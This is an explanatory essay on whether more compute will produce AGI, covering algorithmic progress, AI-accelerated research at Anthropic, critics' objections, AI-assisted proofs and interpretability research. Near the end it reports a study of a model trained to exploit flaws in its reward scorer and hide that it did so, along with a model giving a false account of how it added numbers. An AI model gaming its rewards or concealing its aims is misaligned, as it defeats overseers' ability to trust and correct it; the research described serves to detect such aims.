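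Cotra's anchors are stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, which already included the transformer. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, the total gain is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold. A run of 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would then be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, slightly above Cotra's median for transformative AI. If the gain over the decade is only 100-fold, the same run is equivalent to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, below the median for her short-horizon anchor. The difference between these two assumptions about algorithms changes the result about 590-fold, while the difference between 5-fold and 1.5-fold growth in compute changes it about 120-fold.

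### The falling price of a given score

The price of using AI is easier to observe than the efficiency of training it. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is six times as fast as the price of compute has fallen, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the decline.

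Their example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a decline that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at 725-fold. That is much faster than the typical 13-fold a year, which comes to about 47-fold in 18 months. Other estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one math benchmark and 3.2-fold on a second.

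A falling price helps scaling indirectly, because developers can serve the same users with fewer chips and use the rest for training or to let a model work longer on each problem. But the estimate covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it doesn't indicate how much a higher score will cost the first time. A later, cheaper model may also do well partly because its developers had the benchmark in mind.

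### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems could do much of the work of improving algorithms, progress might accelerate even if compute grew more slowly. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

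The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's unreleased models matter here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace before or after. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

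The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which removes one explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed when it began in late 2025. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering.

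Readers cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks but hardly faster than before at running a research program.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling would mean individual researchers have sped up far more. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

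1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows as before, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
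3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the doubled pace takes still more. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But self-reports are a weak check, and the second step depends on an assumed formula. If labor mattered more than experiments, a much smaller speed-up would be enough. The third step also works against runaway acceleration, since researchers need an ever larger boost from AI just to hold the new pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of possible bottlenecks were redacted.

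By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. Automating some steps does not necessarily speed up the whole process, because the steps people still do may limit the overall speed.

The two companies may differ, or the findings may conflict less than they seem to. METR's alternative analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration.

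On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, so people may still be steering most of the work. The situation may also have changed since the October report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no new measurement, and faster releases are weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

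## What might more compute fail to supply?

METR found faster progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. Models could keep improving at those tasks and still lack an ability that ordinary work requires. Critics of the present-methods claim have named four candidates: learning a new skill from a few examples, learning on the job over months, understanding the physical world, and doing good work that no program can check. If present methods cannot supply one of these abilities, models should stay weak at it however much compute developers add. The systems of late 2026 therefore partly test each objection.

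### Learning from a few examples

People pick up many skills with little practice. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of a Florida teenager who passed the driving test after about 50 hours behind the wheel. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. The AI in Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million miles on roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. Even so, a Waymo may still drive in circles. The teenager had already spent years learning to see and move, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

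Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 podcast interview that models generalize far worse than people, which would explain why they do well on tests but disappoint in practical use. He compared two students of competitive programming. The first practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the second practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Models resemble the first student, he argued, but most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do, and he said the field had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

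If he is right, a model should need a lot of practice with each new kind of task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, tests this with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on 96% of levels OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median person tested. It worked out a game's mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

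Astra's score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records. A person who forgot everything except a few notes between moves would also do worse. The second harness supplied memory, but the reasoning it preserved was the model's own, so Constantin (2026) is only half right to credit the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

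Scores have since risen further. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the memory-preserving harness. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, the best score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

These results are strong evidence that present methods can produce a system that learns a new task from little experience. They don't settle whether the ability extends beyond small, tidy games. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, but that a gap between those settings and the real world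 might remain. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, said that people repeatedly mistake a new model for AGI, then find after about a month that it feels dumb. He couldn't predict how many more times this would happen.

### Failing easy questions

Someone looking at a photo of several coffee mugs can easily count the ones with no steam rising from them, but several leading models get this wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions, including this one. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The exam includes an original only if at least one of five models from early 2026 answered it wrongly at least once in four tries.

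The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of questions counted only if a model was consistently right across all its variants and repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Given several chances, the top five could solve every family, so they had the ability but did not use it every time.

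Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 simple steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never notices them, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

A model that checks its work can do much better. The researchers also chose these questions because models had failed them, so most simple questions are probably easier for models. Still, an employee who miscounted objects this often would cause trouble.

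Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. This pattern doesn't fit Sutskever's objection especially well, because a general failure to generalize should cause mistakes in every subject. A specific weakness in reading images would cause mostly visual mistakes. But the 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve images, so it is only weak evidence for this narrower explanation.

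### Learning that lasts

*Continual learning* means learning during use and retaining what is learned, as people do. In the February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't help it improve as he would an employee. Patel therefore doubts that AI will change the world very much without this ability.

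The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. The trouble is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which, as The Decoder explains, new information overwrites what a system has already learned. A small extension of the taxi example shows how it happens. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and predicts fares in two cities:

price in city A = *a* × distance

price in city B = (*a* + *b*) × distance

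Suppose a model predicts the price of a ride per kilometer as *a* in city A and *a* + *b* in city B. Training on city A, where the price is $3, gives *a* = 3 and leaves *b* at 0. The model then trains only on city B, where the price is $5. Raising *b* to 2 would make the predictions right in both cities. But the loss has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. The model now predicts the right price in city B but is off by $1 per kilometer in city A. The two weights could represent both prices, but none of the new examples penalized a change in *a*.

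Pretraining largely avoids catastrophic forgetting by mixing all subjects together, so the weights keep being adjusted to fit each one. Developers can mix old data into later training too, but doing so for every small lesson on the job would take a lot of compute. Networks that train for a very long time also tend to lose their ability to learn anything new. To address this loss, Sutton's group designed *continual backprop*, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units to random values so the network always has fresh ones to learn with. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop.

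### A world bigger than any model

Sutton and Javed, his former student, argue that even a larger model would need continual learning. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from an AI institute in Alberta, summarizes Javed's *big world hypothesis* that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best solution. A driver can't memorize the state of every road on Earth but can keep track of this week's construction on the way to work. Similarly, a model with limited capacity should keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton and Javed are skeptical of synthetic data for the same reason, since a simulator is also far simpler than the world.

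*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. It models an environment that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off depending on their neighbors. The agent is a pattern inside the grid, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. The paper defines a measure called *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behavior is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. By this measure, an agent of any size that stops learning does worse than it could. In the experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more of it as their size increased.

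The result is less damaging to present methods than it may seem. The measure rewards continual adaptation, so an agent that stops adapting is bound to score poorly. The mathematics also covers any change in an agent's internal state, including a growing record of what it has seen. A language model with fixed weights can have such a record in its input.

Amodei relied on this in his reply to the objection, telling Patel that the broad knowledge from training and the learning that models do within their input "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. An engineer might need six months to get to know a company's code, but a model can read it all before starting. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not high on the list of complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. He was not certain this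 would be enough, and he saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway.

Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn. A video editor's sense of what an audience likes is not written down anywhere. The length of the input is also a problem. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 9 million words in 125 working days, or roughly 12 million tokens, not counting everything else the person sees. Users report that models get worse at using their input as it grows. Amodei attributed this to developers training models on shorter inputs than they later serve, and said that handling longer inputs is an engineering problem, mainly that of fitting a model's working memory onto the chips.

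Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores support both men. Better memory raised the score by 37 points without any change to the weights, as Amodei's view predicts, but the lower score shows how much a model loses without that memory. The games are much shorter than six months at a job. Deciding between the two views would take a comparable test of whether a model with a long record of its work improves over months as a good employee does, and nobody has published one.

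### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. Text leaves out much of what people know from living in the world, such as how a full cup behaves when tilted, because writers assume readers know it too. On this view, models trained mostly on text should reason poorly about cause and effect, and so make errors in long plans as well as in controlling robots.

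LeCun's alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. During training, one network summarizes the visible part of a video as a list of numbers, and another does the same for a hidden part. The system learns to predict the summary of the hidden part rather than its pixels. A model that predicts pixels has to guess how every leaf on a roadside tree will move, while a summary can omit the leaves and keep the path of an approaching car. *Transformer* reports that a robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to predicting the effects of actions in general, including abstract ones such as launching a product.

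The main reply is that a model may have to build an internal picture of the world to predict text well. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the network's activations represented the board and that it used this representation to choose legal moves. A later experiment showed that good predictions do not guarantee an accurate model of the world. Researchers trained transformers on driving directions for New York City until their predictions were nearly flawless, then reconstructed the map that the networks had apparently learned, which was full of impossible streets.

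Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. Astra built working models of unfamiliar games, as LeCun's critics would expect, but those games have simple, exact rules. The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam fit LeCun's objection better. Leading models now train on images as well as text, so a shortage of visual data no longer fully explains these errors.

World models will still need scale. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, called current ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will need far more data to make a leap like the one language models made after GPT-2. That data is hard to get, so startups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry.

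How much the objection matters depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system that cannot drive or fold laundry could still match people in intellectual work. But architects use physical intuition too, as do surgeons when they plan operations, and a model without it would fall short in such jobs even if it never had to touch anything.

### Work that no program can check

Much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer. The method works best in math and code because a checker can grade millions of attempts quickly and rarely passes a wrong answer. For a novel or a business plan, the grader has to be a person, who is slow, or another model, which may give high scores to work that merely sounds good. Training strengthens whatever traits the grader scores highly, and more compute strengthens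 them further.

If the objection is right, models will advance quickly where success is easy to check and lag elsewhere. Amodei told Patel that he was about 90% confident of reaching his country of geniuses within ten years, and that some of his remaining doubt concerned tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel replied that people become good at both kinds of task, so the distinction itself suggests that models do not generalize as people do. Amodei answered that skills learned on checkable tasks already transfer substantially to others, though in the bad case they would transfer only partly.

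Rich Sutton goes further, arguing that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. In an interview with Transformer, former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao compared a language model to a net that will always have holes, even if developers weave it more densely with more data and weights.

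### Three proofs

In the fall of 2026, AI systems solved three of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. People contributed to the three solutions in very different ways.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed, under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by a single agent. The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

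Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied on language models in a personal collaboration that progressed slowly for most of a year. In August they proved blowup for two related sets of equations. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read, but the proof-checking software Lean confirmed it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20 the two announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, one that needs no outside force.

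The *Unique Games Conjecture* implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and says the proof uses a completely new construction. Her judgment suggests that the central idea did not come from earlier human work, though it doesn't show how much compute the search took.

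The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, found together with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in the year, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new related result.

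The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Lean checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier results. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that this is a much stricter test than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code, and all accepted it. However, there is no version that people can follow. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

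These proofs refute the claim that language models cannot discover anything new, because models supplied ideas that generations of experts had missed. The narrower objection about checking still stands, because it predicts that models will succeed most in mathematics. Lean can identify exactly which step of a proof fails, as many times as needed, so developers can turn additional compute into additional attempts with little risk of rewarding a wrong answer. Historians and managers have no comparable tool. The proofs also differ in how well they support the case for compute alone. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result involved work on a scale no human team could match, whereas Alpöge's choice of direction was important for the Riemann proof.

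### The same models at the office

Models have, however, fallen short in tests on ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested popular models on job tasks from more than 50 industries, and that the models scored below 25%. That was in July, and developers have released much stronger models since.

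We would expect a large gap between a model's performance on proofs and on office work if the objection about checking is right, but also if the other objections are. Office work depends on context that nobody has written down, and it often takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. Neither test isolates the cause. Researchers could instead vary one factor at a time, for example by giving a model a complete record of a team's past work and measuring how much the gap shrinks.

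### Objections to language models or to scale?

It would be easy to read these critics as opponents of learning at scale, but most of them want to scale up a different learner:

| Critic | What today's language models lack | What to build instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Javed | Continual learning from their own experience | Agents that never stop learning |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world | JEPA systems trained on video and action |
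| David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research | Learning that does not start from human data | RL agents that learn everything by trial and error |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalization | Not disclosed |
| Cao | Concepts that can change after training | Language models joined to symbolic reasoning |

Only Cao would return to something like the hand-built structures of early AI. In his company's best-known example, its system designed a 3D-printed sheet, modeled on a butterfly wing, to be strong, light and flexible. Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar, so the example does not show that symbolic reasoning was necessary.

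Silver has the most direct evidence for a rival approach, since AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without training on human games. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to extend that method. But AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear winner. Where those are missing, pure reinforcement learning has a harder checking problem than language models, which can at least start from what people have written about novels and business plans.

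Sutton's proposal is OaK, short for options and knowledge. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an RL system that keeps learning in every part, learns a separate step size for each weight, and continually invents new abstractions to plan with. Sequoia Capital says he and Javed are aiming for a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, as a brain does. If they succeeded, the reachable-compute claim would be true by a wide margin, and the present-methods claim would be false.

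The companies that scale the most also allow for the possibility that more compute won't be enough. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has estimated about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a new idea. Developers added large-scale RL and long reasoning to language models after GPT-3, and most people now regard both as present methods. If someone solves catastrophic forgetting next year with a modest change to gradient descent, supporters of scaling will call it an improvement, while Sutton will call it the missing piece. A claim about present methods is therefore testable only if it is tied to a date. For the methods of December 2026, the evidence is strongest against the objection about learning from few examples, at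 least in small worlds, and weakest against the objection about lasting learning, which researchers have hardly tested.

### How near are these systems to AGI?

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching a median person on most cognitive tasks. The best systems of late 2026 are very close to that level and may already have reached it. Few people can write software or solve hard science problems as well as these models do. Because the definition only requires most tasks, failing at some, such as those involving coffee mugs, would not rule a system out. The main reason for doubt is long projects, since "most cognitive tasks" could include holding down a job.

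ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met that standard on the games in ARC-AGI-3, if efficiency is measured by the number of actions. Its best run on the benchmark cost about $19,000, so it would fail if efficiency were measured by cost or energy. The definition also covers skills such as driving and video editing, which no model has been shown to learn as efficiently as people do. Bennett's artificial scientist would be even further away, because it has to use both few examples and little energy.

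OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that Astra's puzzle scores do not establish whether it meets this definition, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from real occupational tasks. Hong's results suggest that even the newer models do not meet the definition.

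Hendrycks and colleagues treat a very long input as a workaround for missing long-term memory, not a substitute for it. A model with fixed weights therefore fails their test, even if it can prove many theorems. It would also lose points for visual errors.

The standard of matching people in nearly all intellectual work falls between these. Current systems do some of that work better than nearly everyone, but do other parts too poorly to satisfy an ordinary employer. Amodei said in February 2026 that he did not believe AI was basically at AGI, and that if the "country of geniuses" existed, everyone in Washington would know. The year's famous proofs came after he said this, but they don't show whether AI can do most of what he was describing, including working alongside people for months and learning what they want.

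## Can people understand a system that was grown?

A model's developers can read every one of its weights and still not know why it miscounts steaming coffee mugs. *Interpretability* is research into what a trained network computes internally. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's site for this research, the company's researchers write of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

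MYCIN could show a doctor the rule it was applying because a person had written that rule. Nobody writes a network's weights, and a single weight means little by itself. In the taxi example with two cities, the model predicts *a* + *b* for city B, so weights of 3 and 2 give the right price of $5, and so do 4 and 1. Someone who knows only that *b* is 1 can't work out the price in city B. In GPT-3, a prediction can depend on billions of such numbers at once. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early description of interpretability that compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The compiled program is complete and a computer can run it, but it has lost the programmer's names and comments, whereas a network never had any.

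### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have come closest to a full explanation with very small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with about 226,000 weights that had learned addition *modulo 113*. It adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

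Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle. A 12-hour clock is enough to show the arithmetic. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

9: cos 270° = 0, sin 270° = −1

5: cos 150° = −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5

Two formulas from school trigonometry combine these four numbers into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

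cos(total) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(total) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder. It then scores every possible answer *c* by how close its angle is to the total:

score of *c* = cos(60° − 30° × *c*)

The right answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87. This margin is small, and it would be smaller with 113 numbers, where the neighbors would score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation with several faster waves and adds the scores. On the clock, a second wave might advance 150° per hour instead of 30°. The right answer scores 1 on that wave too, but its neighbors score −0.87. Over both waves, the right answer's total is 2 and no other answer's total is more than 1. The trained network mainly used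 five waves, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over the 113 numbers. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2.

The network learned to use trigonometry without being told to. The regular pattern in its weights might have been a by-product with no effect on the answers, so the researchers tested their explanation by altering the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five waves from its output, and slightly better than the unaltered network when they removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with short formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%.

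Their explanation also accounts for a sudden jump in performance. The network soon gave the right answer for every pair in its training data, but it did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured the waves separately and found that they had been growing since about pass 1,400, even though the scores on new pairs barely changed for the next 8,000 passes. During that time, the network still relied on memorized answers. Training also penalized large weights, which eventually removed the memorized answers, and the network then used the waves alone. But the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure, and they had no general way to predict when another jump would occur.

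Even for a small network that does modular addition, the explanation is incomplete. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues showed that one layer's output fits the trigonometric formulas but did not explain how the layer produces it. The explanation also doesn't cover every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work, and GPT-3 has about 770,000 times as many weights as the network they studied.

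### Several concepts in one neuron

A *neuron* in a network is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. Language models would be easier to study if each neuron stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts like this:

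| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Together, the two neurons identify the concept whenever a text contains only one. If a text contains all three, the activations add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are rare, and most concepts are absent from most sentences.

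A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a combination of *features* from a much larger set and then rebuilds the original activations from those features. Its training lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = error in the rebuilt activations + penalty × total activity of the features

The error term keeps the features informative, and the penalty keeps most of them switched off at any moment. In the table's example, a good result would be one feature for each concept. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

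A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced these connections in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method builds a *replacement model*, which has 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses the others and the final answer. They drop the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*.

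The replacement model only approximates the original, so the graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also copies the original model's *attention*, which moves information between words, without explaining why the model attends to one word rather than another. The graphs are therefore hypotheses, which the researchers tested by changing activations in the original model.

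### Rhymes, sums and a hidden aim

In a simple case, Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. It had evidently used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

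The model also planned rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, because it produces one word at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This fits Karnofsky's suggestion that training on very short steps can produce competence at longer tasks. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their tool missed the plan.

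To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and that it learns this separately from how to add.

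The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and got 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. It had learned a piece of arithmetic it could use in very different contexts.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some interventions also required unnaturally strong changes. The researchers had to set some features to about six times their normal activation, for example, to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. Such an experiment shows that a feature can control the answer, but it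 is weaker evidence that the feature does so in ordinary use.

They also examined a model that colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they removed the dialogue format. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from 48% to 12%. This is encouraging for efforts to find hidden aims in models, but the researchers already knew this model's aim, and they warn that their method would very likely miss important problems in other models.

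### Doubts about full explanations

Sparse autoencoders have attracted much of the criticism. *Sparse Coding*, part of an online review of AI safety research, includes one critique reporting that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Another reports that they can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Readable labels are therefore poor evidence that a tool has found the parts a network uses. Changing the features and watching the output is a better test, which is why Lindsey and colleagues relied on it.

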